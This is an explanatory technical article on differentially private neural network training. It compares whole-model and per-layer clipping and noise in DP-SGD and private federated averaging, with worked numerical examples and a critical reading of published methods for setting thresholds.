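# Whole-model and per-layer noise in differentially private neural network training

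## What do clipping and noise do in private training, and what can be done per layer?

Differentially private training fits a machine learning model to personal data so that the finished model depends very little on any one person's data. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. If a hospital publishes a model for diagnosing cancer, an attacker who studies the model's predictions can sometimes work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training set, or even extract training data, as the tutorial *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* explains.

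Private training changes gradient descent by shortening any example's gradient that exceeds a set limit (clipping) and adding random noise before each update. Both steps tend to reduce accuracy. An engineer can apply them to all of a neural network's parameters at once or layer by layer, and researchers disagree about which approach loses less accuracy.

### The guarantee

A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

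Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that made the method workable for deep networks, uses this form of the definition. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105, apart from δ. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. Although this last bound is loose, *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) counts any ε up to 10 as reasonable protection for a machine learning model, and calls it strong only when ε is 1 or less. These tiers are based more on what deployed systems and published experiments have achieved than on the formula. The δ term allows for a small probability of failure. In the worst case a procedure could expose each of n records with probability δ, so the usual advice is to keep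 δ far below 1/n.

"Differ in one record" can also mean several things. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) lists three conventions: adding or removing a record, replacing it with another, or setting it to zero. Suppose the records are numbers between −1 and 1 and the output is their sum. Removing a record changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing one can change it by 2. At the same ε, a guarantee under the replacement rule is therefore roughly twice as strong as one under the add-or-remove rule, so two papers that both report ε = 3 may not have the same level of privacy.

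Private training can greatly reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) reports accuracy of around 90% for the best non-private models and 39.2% for a fully private one with ε = 8. Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. For a single architecture trained both ways, Ponomareva and colleagues report 76.8% without privacy and 32.4% with it, again at ε = 8.

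### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

To make a computed quantity private, one first asks how far a single record could move it. The sensitivity Δ is the largest such movement over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, measured here as a Euclidean distance. The Gaussian mechanism then releases the true value plus normally distributed noise of standard deviation σΔ on every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier. For a single release with ε below 1, the classical formula is

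σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives σ ≈ 9.7, so the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation almost ten times the largest change any one record could cause. The guarantee depends only on the ratio of noise to sensitivity, so doubling both leaves ε unchanged.

Anything computed from the noisy value without going back to the data keeps the same privacy guarantee, so if every gradient that reaches the parameters is private, the trained parameters are private too. A neural network's gradient has no known upper limit on its length, and therefore no usable sensitivity, so private training clips the gradient to impose a limit.

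### One step of DP-SGD

The algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, differentially private stochastic gradient descent or DP-SGD, begins each step by drawing a random batch: it picks each of the N training examples independently with probability q, so that the expected batch size is L = qN. For every example i in the batch it computes a separate gradient g_i, where ordinary training would need only the average. It compares the length of g_i with a threshold C. A gradient shorter than C stays as it is, and the algorithm scales a longer one down to length C, keeping its direction. It sums the results, adds noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by L, and moves the parameters θ against the outcome with learning rate η:

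θ ← θ − (η/L) · [ Σ_i g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

For example, a network with three parameters might be trained with C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of three examples, whose gradients are (3, 0, 4), (0.3, 0.4, 0) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0, 0.8). The others have lengths 0.5 and 1, so clipping leaves them unchanged. The sum is (0.9, −0.2, 1.6). Without the first example, the sum would differ by (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. Clipping prevents any example from changing the sum by more than this, so the sensitivity of the sum is C.

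Suppose the random draw is (0.5, −1.1, 0.2). The noisy sum becomes (1.4, −1.3, 1.8), and after we divide by 3 and multiply by a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.047, 0.043, −0.060). Most of the second parameter's movement is noise. In a batch of three thousand similar examples, the second coordinate of the sum would be near −200 while the noise would still have a standard deviation of 1, which is why very large batches help in private training.

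Lowering the clipping threshold C reduces the noise required but distorts more gradients, so practitioners tune C or estimate it from the data during training.

### Counting over many steps

Each step uses the data again, so the privacy losses accumulate. A procedure called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε from σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps and δ. This total does not depend on the number of parameters. It also does not depend on the threshold C, because the noise scales with C.

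The ε reported for a training run depends a good deal on how tight the accountant's bound is. For a run of 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues prove ε ≈ 1.26 with their moments accountant. The best general theorem available before it gives 9.34 for the same run. Later accountants have improved on the moments accountant by smaller margins. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, with a million training examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and a hundred passes over the data, ε falls from 4.95 to 4.62.

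These totals assume that each batch is sampled at random, because uncertainty about whether a step used a particular example adds privacy. Much training software instead shuffles the data and goes through it in order. Ponomareva and colleagues say it is common, though inaccurate, to train this way and report the ε for random sampling.

### Private federated averaging

In federated learning, the data never leaves the devices that hold it. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging. A server sends the current model to a selection of clients. Each client runs several steps of gradient descent on its own data and returns the change in its parameters, called its update. The server then averages the updates to produce a new shared model. Because clients take several steps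 between exchanges, the method needs 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending back a gradient at every step.

The private version treats a client's update much as DP-SGD treats an example's gradient. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm in which the server picks each user at random with a fixed probability. Each picked user's update is clipped as a whole, however many local steps and examples went into it. The server sums the clipped updates, divides by n, the expected number of users picked, and adds noise. One user can shift the average by at most C/n, so the noise has standard deviation σC/n on each parameter.

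Their experiments, which trained a next-word predictor on posts by 763,430 Reddit users, show how much the number of users per round, n, matters. With C = 20 and 100 users per round, the sensitivity is 20/100 = 0.2, and noise at σ = 1 destroyed the model's accuracy. With C = 15 and 1,250 users, the sensitivity is 15/1,250 = 0.012, and 3,000 rounds satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1.97 and δ = 10⁻⁹. With 5,000 users, the noise falls to 0.003, and the model predicts the next word correctly 17.49% of the time at ε ≈ 4.6, against 17.62% without privacy. The 17.49% is an estimate, because full-size runs required too much computation. The team instead trained with 100 users per round and added the noise that 5,000 would have needed. To justify this, they relied on a check at the 0.012 noise level, where runs with 100 and 1,250 users had almost identical accuracy curves.

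### Noise from the server or from the client

In the scheme just described, the server receives every update without noise and adds noise once, to the aggregate. This is called central noise, and it requires users to trust the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, describes this as the typical arrangement. With local noise, each client adds noise to its own update before sending it, so the update reveals little even to the server.

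With n clients, local noise leaves the average √n times noisier than central noise does. Each client must hide its whole update on its own, so it adds noise of standard deviation σC. Independent noises partly cancel when the server adds them, so their sum has standard deviation √n·σC and the average has σC/√n, compared with σC/n for central noise. In the Reddit setting with C = 15, σ = 1 and 1,250 users, central noise comes to 0.012 per parameter and local noise to 0.42, twice the level that ruined the model. Reducing local noise to 0.012 would take more than 1.5 million users in every round, about double the number in the dataset. A strict local guarantee needs even more noise, because it must cover any two updates a client might send, and two vectors of length C can lie 2C apart.

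A compromise between local and central noise is to use a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Each of the n clients can then add noise smaller by a factor of √n than local privacy would require, and the total matches central noise. Ponomareva and colleagues prefer this to local noise wherever it is feasible. *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021) points out that each client's share of the noise is too small to protect that client on its own. The guarantee therefore depends on the protocol summing the shares correctly.

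### What counts as one record

The definition of differential privacy does not specify what counts as a record. DP-SGD as described above gives example-level privacy, meaning its ε covers the presence of one training example. Private federated averaging gives user-level privacy, which covers everything one user contributed. The difference is large when users contribute many examples. Someone typing on a phone may supply thousands, several of which may contain the same sensitive phrase. A general theorem converts an example-level guarantee into a user-level one, but the result is much weaker. For a model with example-level ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ and at most 20 examples per user, Ponomareva and colleagues obtain user-level ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

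Papers on federated learning often conflate where the noise is added with the privacy unit. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compare a local method, in which each participant runs DP-SGD on its own data to protect single records, with a central method, in which the server clips and noises whole updates to protect participants. In one test with four participants, the accuracy of a membership inference attack fell from 75% to 55% under the local method at ε = 8.6 and to 52% under the central method at ε = 5.8. Those two values of ε apply to different privacy units, so ranking the methods by them would be a mistake.

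The choice of privacy unit is also separate from how a method treats layers. The gradients in a batch can be arranged in a table with a row for each example or user and a column for each parameter. The privacy unit determines what a row represents, and a layer is a group of columns. Someone's data affects all the columns, so a "layer-wise" method still has to protect the entire row, whether that row represents an example or a user.

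### Three choices behind the word "layer-wise"

A method called "layer-wise" or "per-layer" may differ from plain DP-SGD in how it clips gradients, distributes noise, or accounts for privacy loss. It can do any one of these per layer without doing the others that way.

Flat clipping compares the length of the whole gradient with one threshold C. Per-layer clipping gives each layer k its own threshold C_k and scales that layer's part of the gradient separately. The whole clipped gradient then has length at most √(ΣC_k²), which replaces C as the sensitivity. McMahan and colleagues tried both on their language model, whose parameters form 11 vectors. In the per-layer version they set every threshold to C/√11, which keeps the sensitivity at C and the noise unchanged. Per-layer clipping can save time, because backpropagation computes gradients from the last layer to the first and flat clipping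 has to wait until it finishes. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping*, clip each layer as soon as its gradient is ready. In one fine-tuning task, their private training ran less than 15% slower than ordinary training.

Per-layer clipping can be combined with uniform noise, which has the same standard deviation on every parameter. He and colleagues do this in most of their experiments. They also describe an alternative that divides each layer's clipped sum by its threshold, adds equal noise to all the layers, and multiplies by the threshold again, so layers with larger thresholds receive more noise. For example, suppose two layers have thresholds 0.6 and 0.8, which gives a combined sensitivity of 1, and σ = 1. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both layers. The alternative gives 0.85 in the first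 and 1.13 in the second, with the same privacy guarantee. *LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a federated method, instead clips the whole gradient with a single bound and then sets the noise layer by layer.

One can count privacy loss by treating the full gradient as one release with one noise multiplier, or by treating each layer as a separate release and combining the losses. Every example affects every layer, so the layers' losses accumulate and the ε of a single layer is never the ε of the model. Abadi and colleagues allow a different threshold and noise scale for each layer, and their privacy accountant adds up the losses from all of them. The two methods agree with thresholds of C/√11 and uniform noise, but not with flat clipping, where any one of the 11 vectors might by itself have length C. Counting them separately then gives the privacy loss of 11 full releases, as if the noise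 were 3.3 times smaller than it is.

| Work | Clipping | Noise | Privacy unit | Who adds the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | One threshold in the basic algorithm; one per layer allowed | Uniform in the basic algorithm; per layer allowed | Example | Whoever trains the model |
| McMahan and colleagues | Flat or per layer | Uniform | User | Server |
| He and colleagues | Per layer | Uniform, or in proportion to each layer's threshold | Example | Whoever trains the model |
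| Li and colleagues | One bound | Per layer, on selected layers | Example | Client |

The full title of the paper in the last row calls its method "local" and "layer-wise", but "layer-wise" describes only the noise, and "local" means only that the clients add it. The guarantee covers one sample, not one client. Li and colleagues assume a fully trusted server and defend against another client who sees the shared model. Noise added by the server would protect equally well against that attacker and distort the average less.

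## Why might noise added to the whole model cost more accuracy?

Li and colleagues argue that much of the noise in whole-model methods is wasted. They say earlier federated methods treat each client's network as a single entity and add noise throughout it, including to layers that hold little or no private information but are essential for accurate prediction. The server then averages the noisy models, which makes the shared model worse. They prefer to put most of the noise into layers that reveal a lot about the training data and matter little for accuracy.

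Per-layer noise can preserve more accuracy than whole-model noise only if layers differ in how much a given amount of noise disturbs them, how much accuracy depends on them, and how much they reveal about the training data. The layers that matter most for accuracy must also not be the ones that reveal most. Otherwise, the layers that most need noise would be the ones where it reduces accuracy most.

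### Size and gradient length

Independent noise of standard deviation σ_k on each of d parameters forms a vector of length about σ_k√d. A large layer therefore receives a longer noise vector than a small one, even when every parameter gets noise of the same standard deviation. For example, a network might have one layer of 100 parameters and one of 10,000, with a summed clipped gradient of length 300 in each.

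| | Small layer | Large layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 | 10,000 |
| Noise on each parameter (standard deviation) | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the noise | about 10 | about 100 |
| Length of the summed gradient | 300 | 300 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio (lengths) | 30 | 3 |

The ratios differ because the large layer spreads the same gradient length over a hundred times as many parameters. A typical gradient entry is about 30 in the small layer and 3 in the large one, against noise of 1 in each. If the large layer's gradient had length 3,000, the ratios would be equal. Uniform noise is therefore hardest on layers whose gradients are short for their size. (Some papers report this ratio differently. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection*, compare squared lengths, which would turn 30 and 3 into 900 and 9, and they use each layer's sensitivity in place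 of its actual gradient.)

Real networks vary at least this much. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) lists weight matrices in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, that range from 5,120 entries to about 2.4 million. Noise of the same scale in every entry has a norm about 21 times as large in the largest matrix as in the smallest.

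Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, find that gradient lengths also differ between blocks of parameters when fine-tuning transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The differences are especially large in designs that normalise activations after each residual connection rather than before it. The pattern can change during training, so the layer that uniform noise harms most may change too. When He and colleagues trained an image classifier privately, gradients were short in every layer at first, and later grew long in the layers near the input.

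Ratios of 30 and 3 are much higher than private training usually achieves. When Shanmugam and colleagues trained an image classifier at ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ratio for the whole gradient was 0.06 with batches of 256 and 1.75 with batches of 4,096. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it never rose above 0.20.

They also calculated, for each of ResNet-18's 21 weight matrices, whether the strongest direction in the gradient would still be recognisable under the noise. With batches of 256, it would be for 18 of them. The three that failed were all among the seven largest, which fits the two-layer example. But size was not the only factor, because another matrix of exactly the same shape as two of the failures passed. The strongest direction in its gradient was more dominant.

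Making a network wider worsens the problem. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) derive each layer's noise-to-signal ratio and find that it grows with the layer's width. Changing the layer's learning rate doesn't lower this ratio, because the learning rate multiplies signal and noise equally.

A low ratio does not necessarily reduce accuracy, however, because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels over a run, while the gradient tends to keep some of its direction. Wang and colleagues stress that private training can still produce useful models when the noise is larger than the signal. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shanmugam and colleagues, DP-SGD reached 39.4% accuracy with batches of 256 and 39.3% with batches of 4,096, although the ratio was nearly thirty times higher with the larger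 batches. The larger batches allowed only 600 steps instead of 9,750, so the shorter training may have offset the benefit of cleaner gradients.

### Importance for accuracy

Noise also damages the model more in some layers than in others. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, took a trained language model with 30 layers and added noise to one layer at a time, with a standard deviation half that of the layer's weights. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, started at 22.6. Noise in layer 11 raised it to 4,323, while noise in layer 17 lowered it to 18.5.

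This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and ten test sentences, and the experiment added noise to the weights only after training. Private training adds noise to gradients throughout a run, so later steps can correct some of the damage. Still, the gap is so wide that layers probably differ in how well they tolerate noise.

The same experiments show that a layer can be important without being especially sensitive to noise. When Wietrzykowski replaced the weights of layer 24 with the average of its neighbours' weights, perplexity more than doubled, but adding noise to that layer raised perplexity only to 26.8. The choice of where to add noise should depend on how well each layer tolerates it, and a layer's general importance is an imperfect guide to that.

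The signal-to-noise ratio is also an imperfect guide to where noise reduces accuracy most. Tomihari and Sato find that blocks with large gradients often have high curvature, meaning the loss changes sharply as their parameters move. A random step of a given size can do more harm there than in a flatter part of the network. In the two-layer example, noise in the small layer might reduce accuracy more even if that layer has the better ratio.

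### What layers reveal

Most evidence that some layers leak more than others comes from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. In *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations via Layer-wise MIA-risk-aware DP-SGD*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked the outputs of individual layers, which some commercial services supply to their customers. The attack worked better on deeper layers. The table gives its accuracy at the shallowest and deepest convolutional layers they report, with ordinary training and with DP-SGD at ε = 8.

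| Network and data | Layer | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 59.6% | 57.0% |
| | 8 | 73.1% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| | 17 | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| VGG-16, photographs of faces | 1 | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| | 13 | 72.4% | 68.5% |

Uniform noise weakened the attack at both ends of each network but left the deeper layers more exposed than the shallow ones. Meng and colleagues conclude that uniform noise can give shallow layers more noise than they need and deep layers too little.

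The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The eighth layer's output depends on the parameters of every layer before it, so a stronger attack at that point does not mean that the eighth layer's own parameters hold more private information. The attack measures the private information accumulated across all layers up to a given depth, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to each layer's gradient, which the attack does not use.

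Fang and Kim (2026), in *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*, address the question more directly by scoring individual weights. They fine-tuned a trained model to keep fitting its training examples while losing its ability to classify other examples, and recorded which weights contributed most to the change. A very small fraction of weights accounted for most of the privacy vulnerability. Most of those weights also mattered for accuracy, which weakens the case against uniform noise. The correlation between a weight's vulnerability and its importance for accuracy was 0.94 in the convolutional layers of ResNet-18 and 0.91 in the main layers of a vision transformer. These layers contain more than 99% of each network's weights.

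Some of that correlation probably comes from the method itself, because both scores multiply a weight by its gradient and both use the loss on the training examples. The argument does get some support from the last linear layers, where most weights were not vulnerable, though some may matter for accuracy. But those layers contain only about half a percent of the weights, so leaving them out would remove little of the noise.

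Li and colleagues' method assumes that the layers with large weights are the ones that matter for prediction and that they also carry the important private information. Their objection to whole-model noise, however, concerns layers that matter for prediction but reveal little private information. Neither their assumption nor Fang and Kim's results suggest that there are many such layers.

### Equal privacy loss and the harm from clipping

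There is a strong case that uniform noise affects layers unequally, but that doesn't mean a method could add less noise and keep the same privacy guarantee. A layer's resistance to a known attack doesn't reduce the privacy loss counted for it. A layer-wise method has to match the whole-model method's total privacy loss, and its clipping must not harm accuracy more than its reduced noise helps.

Tan and colleagues give the condition for equal privacy loss. If layer k has threshold C_k and layer noise σ_k, the release is at least as private as a whole-model release with noise multiplier σ provided that

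Σ_k C_k²/σ_k² ≤ 1/σ²

Each layer uses part of a fixed allowance, so less noise in one layer requires more in another. Suppose the two layers in the example have equal thresholds, so uniform noise uses half the allowance on each. Reducing the large layer's noise from 1 to 0.75 raises its ratio from 3 to 4, but the small layer's noise must rise to about 2.1, which lowers its ratio from 30 to 14. Halving the large layer's noise is impossible because that layer alone would use twice the allowance. Even with unlimited noise in the small layer, the large layer's ratio could not exceed about 4.2.

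The exchange might still be worthwhile, because a ratio of 14 may be ample for the small layer, and the large layer may need even a small improvement. But the gain is modest, and it depends on how much noise each layer tolerates, which the ratios do not measure.

With flat clipping, adding more noise to the small layer does not allow less noise in the large one, because any one layer's part of a gradient can have the full length C. To reduce the noise in one layer, a method must first limit how much any person can contribute to that layer.

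It must also set those limits without exposing the data. Meng and colleagues keep the noise uniform and reduce the share of the clipped gradient that goes to the more exposed layers. In the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the strongest attack's success from 69.8% to 67.9%, with about the same test accuracy. But they calculate the shares from the batch's unclipped gradients without adding noise, so one example can alter the shares applied to every other example and change the sum by more than C. Their privacy proof doesn't rule this out because it relies only on each example's own gradient staying within C. It therefore doesn't show that the methods compared at ε = 8 are equally private.

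Clipping can weaken the signal. Suppose a method halves both the threshold and the noise in the large layer, which leaves the privacy loss unchanged. If every example's gradient in that layer is already shorter than the new threshold, clipping leaves the gradients unchanged and the signal-to-noise ratio doubles from 3 to 6. If every gradient is as long as the old threshold, clipping halves the signal along with the noise, and the ratio stays at 3. If only some gradients exceed the new threshold, clipping can also change the direction of the summed gradient.

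Clipping each layer's gradients at a fixed threshold can greatly reduce accuracy. He et al. trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with flat clipping and with fixed per-layer thresholds, tuning both. Flat clipping reached 73.9% accuracy and per-layer clipping 67.8%. They suggest that fixed thresholds destroy the proportions between the layers' gradients, which shift during training. Thresholds that adapted to the gradients as training progressed closed the gap.

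## How is each layer's clipping threshold set?

Per-layer clipping divides a fixed total sensitivity among the layers. For a network with K layers and total sensitivity C, the thresholds must satisfy

C_1² + C_2² + … + C_K² = C²

With uniform noise, every parameter receives noise of standard deviation σC, where C is the square root of the sum of the squared layer thresholds, so changing one layer's threshold changes the noise in every layer. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with thresholds of 9 and 12, which make C 15. Raising the first threshold to 16 lets more of that layer's gradient through, but it also raises C to 20 and the noise in both layers by a third. If every gradient reaches its threshold and σ = 1, the ratio of noise standard deviation to gradient length falls from 5/3 to 5/4 in the first layer and rises from 5/4 to 5/3 in the second.

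Tuning each threshold separately is impractical. Trying every combination of five values for each of the 11 parameter vectors in the Reddit language model would take nearly 49 million training runs. Engineers instead use a rule that fixes the proportions between layers and tune only the total.

### Equal and size-based thresholds

The simplest rule gives every layer the threshold C/√K, as in the language model of McMahan and colleagues. It requires no knowledge of the network beyond the number of layers. It is also the default in the per-layer clipping function of Optax, an optimisation library for the JAX programming framework. Optax offers a second rule, in which the threshold grows with the square root of the layer's size:

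C_k = C · √(D_k/D)

Here D_k is the number of parameters in layer k and D is the number in the whole network. The table applies both rules to the earlier network with layers of 100 and 10,000 parameters, using C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 1,000 examples. The longest possible sum occurs when every gradient reaches the threshold and all the gradients point the same way.

| Rule | Layer | Threshold | Longest possible sum | Length of the noise | Highest signal-to-noise ratio (lengths) |
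|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Small | 0.71 | 707 | 10 | 71 |
| Equal | Large | 0.71 | 707 | 100 | 7.1 |
| Size-based | Small | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Size-based | Large | 0.995 | 995 | 100 | 10 |

Size-based thresholds give both layers the same maximum ratio, but whether the large layer benefits depends on its actual gradients. In the earlier example, the summed gradient had length 300 in each layer, as it would if 1,000 examples each contributed a gradient of length 0.3 in the same direction. Equal thresholds would leave these gradients unchanged, giving ratios of 30 for the small layer and 3 for the large one. Size-based thresholds would reduce the small layer's ratio to 10 and leave the large layer's at 3, because the large layer's gradients were already below its lower threshold in the equal case.

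*A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) also suggests taking layer size into account, but its formula, as printed, divides by √(D_k/D) where it should multiply. This would give the small layer a threshold of about 10 and the large layer about 1, for a total sensitivity of 10.1 instead of 1.

Both rules use only public facts about the network, so they use none of the privacy budget. They still require a choice of C, and a value that suits flat clipping may not suit per-layer clipping. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, He and colleagues started from a flat threshold of 1. With equal per-layer thresholds, the best totals they found were 0.1 at ε = 8 and 0.05 at ε = 3, with the learning rate raised in proportion.

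### Joint clipping

Equal and size-based thresholds limit each layer even when the rest of an example's gradient is short. Joint clipping, which McMahan, Andrew and colleagues introduced, lets a layer use whatever allowance the other layers leave. It has four steps:

1. Divide each layer's part of the gradient by a public scale α_k, roughly the length one would expect there.
2. Join the rescaled parts into one vector and clip it to a single threshold S.
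3. Sum over the batch and add noise of the same standard deviation to every coordinate.
4. Multiply each layer by α_k again.

The last step adds more noise to layers with larger scales, as in the rescaling scheme of He and colleagues. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the scales are public.

The paper's example has two vectors, with lengths of up to 1 and 100, that tolerate noise of 0.01 and 1 respectively. For any record, one of them is zero. Flat clipping would use the same noise for both, but noise of 1 would be too much for the short vector, and noise of 0.01 would give the long one almost no protection. Separate thresholds of 1 and 100 allow different noise levels, but the privacy calculation must assume that one record could reach both limits at once. Joint clipping with scales of 1 and 100 and S = 1 rules that out, so it satisfies the guarantee with noise of 0.01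 and 1, where separate clipping would need about 0.014 and 1.4.

Neural network gradients rarely divide so neatly between layers, but joint clipping can still help if few examples have long gradients in every layer at once. With K layers, a gradient with the expected length in every layer has a rescaled length of √K. If most gradients are much shorter than that, S can be lower, which reduces the noise.

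Pichapati and colleagues' AdaClip applies a similar idea to individual parameters. As *DP-MacAdam* (2026) describes it, AdaClip subtracts a running estimate of each coordinate's mean, divides by a running estimate of its scale, clips the result to length 1, adds noise and reverses the transformation. These estimates must come from gradients that already contain noise, or they would reveal private data. AdaClip also has its own setting, which *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) describes as difficult to tune.

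### Automatic clipping

Bu and colleagues noticed that the best private results for large models often came from very small thresholds. In one set of text-generation experiments with GPT-2, the threshold was so low that clipping shortened every gradient at every step. Clipping then amounts to giving all gradients the same length, so they proposed doing this directly. Automatic clipping replaces each example's gradient g with

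g / (‖g‖ + 0.01)

A gradient of length 5 is scaled to length 0.998, and a gradient of length 0.5 to length 0.98. The resulting length is always below 1, so the sensitivity is at most 1, and noise of standard deviation σ gives the same guarantee as ordinary clipping with the same noise multiplier.

The small constant preserves some information about each gradient's length. Suppose a model has one parameter and is trained on two examples, with gradients of 5 and −1. Their true sum is 4. If both were scaled to length exactly 1, they would cancel and the parameter would receive only noise. With the constant, the sum is about 0.008, which is tiny but has the right sign.

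Normalising the gradients leaves no threshold to tune, because multiplying the normalised gradients and the noise by a constant C has the same effect in DP-SGD as multiplying the learning rate by C. In Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by a running measure of gradient size, C cancels out.

The per-layer version normalises each layer separately and multiplies the result by C/√K. If an example's gradient has length 3 in one layer and 0.03 in another, the processed lengths with C = 1 are 0.70 and 0.53, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.3. Normalising removes the need to tune the total threshold, but not the need to decide how to divide it between layers. Bu and colleagues use the example of 9 and 12 to show that the learning rate can absorb a change to all the thresholds together but not a change to only one.

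### Thresholds that adapt during training

Gradient lengths shift during training, so a method can set each layer's threshold at a chosen quantile of that layer's current gradient lengths, such as the median. Finding that quantile privately is difficult.

Andrew and colleagues solved this for flat clipping in federated learning. Their method never calculates the median itself, which could jump a long way when one person's data is removed. It counts how many updates fall below the current threshold, because one person can change that count by at most 1. In each round:

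1. Each user sends a clipped update and a single bit, which is 1 if the update was no longer than the threshold C before clipping and 0 otherwise.
2. The server adds up the bits, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_b, and divides by the expected number of users to get a noisy fraction b̃.
3. The server compares b̃ with the target fraction t and adjusts the threshold:

C ← C · exp(−η_C (b̃ − t))

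For the median, t = 0.5. Suppose C = 1, a round has 100 users, and 70 of their updates fall below the threshold. If the noise added to this count is +4, then b̃ = (70 + 4)/100 = 0.74. With the recommended step size η_C = 0.2, the threshold falls by about 5%, to 0.953. If b̃ had been below 0.5, the threshold would have risen.

Each adjustment multiplies the threshold by a factor, so it can recover quickly from a bad starting value. If every update is longer than the threshold, the threshold grows tenfold in about 25 rounds. Andrew and colleagues therefore start low, at 0.1, because an initial threshold that is too high adds a lot of noise before it comes down.

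The count uses little of the privacy budget. Andrew and colleagues reduce the amount it uses by treating each bit as −½ or +½ instead of 0 or 1, so adding or removing a user changes the sum by only ½. The server adds ½ back to the average, which reveals nothing. They recommend setting σ_b to a twentieth of the expected number of users, or 5 for 100 users. With σ_b at 5 and an overall noise multiplier of 1, the noise on the updates has to rise by only 0.5% to keep the same guarantee.

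He and colleagues extended this method to per-layer clipping by keeping a separate count and threshold for each layer. Every example now affects K counts as well as the gradient. The earlier condition for equal privacy loss applies here too, with each count as an extra release. A count has sensitivity ½ and so costs 1/(4σ_b²), while the gradient costs 1/σ_new², where σ_new is its noise multiplier after the change. Together they must match the cost of ordinary training with noise multiplier σ:

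1/σ² = 1/σ_new² + K/(4σ_b²)

The counts therefore use a fraction

r = Kσ² / (4σ_b²)

of the budget. For K = 75 layers, σ = 1 and r = 1%, σ_b is about 43, and the noise multiplier for the gradient rises from 1 to 1.005. This is the same 0.5% increase as in the flat method, but only because the noise on each count is much larger. Keeping σ_b at 5 would use 75% of the budget.

Large batches make the noisier counts usable. He and colleagues used batches of 4,096 for CIFAR-10, where noise of 43 typically shifts the measured fraction by about 0.01. In a batch of 100, the same noise would shift it by 0.43, and the thresholds would vary considerably from step to step. He and colleagues set r to 1% for image classification and 10% for sentence classification, though 0.01% also gave good accuracy in a separate test on one sentence task at ε = 8.

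The estimated quantiles may not satisfy the constraint on total sensitivity. If two layers have medians of 3 and 4, using these as thresholds gives a total sensitivity of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and noise of 5σ on every parameter. This method is private because the thresholds come from noisy counts, but the noise rises and falls with the size of the gradients. For CIFAR-10, He and colleagues instead rescaled the thresholds to a fixed total C. With C = 1, the medians of 3 and 4 become thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. The quantiles then determine only the proportions between layers, and clipping shortens many more gradients than the target fraction.

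Bu and colleagues object that adaptive methods often replace one setting with others, such as the target quantile and the share of the privacy budget used to estimate it. He and colleagues tuned the target quantile, trying 0.5 to 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 to 0.85 for sentence classification. They argue that the best values for most of the extra settings stayed stable across the tasks they studied. The adaptive method also avoids a search over separate thresholds for dozens of layers.

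### Reading thresholds directly from the data

Clipping each layer at its median gradient length, without adding noise to the median, breaks the privacy guarantee because one example can alter the clipping of all the others. Meng and colleagues' method has the same flaw.

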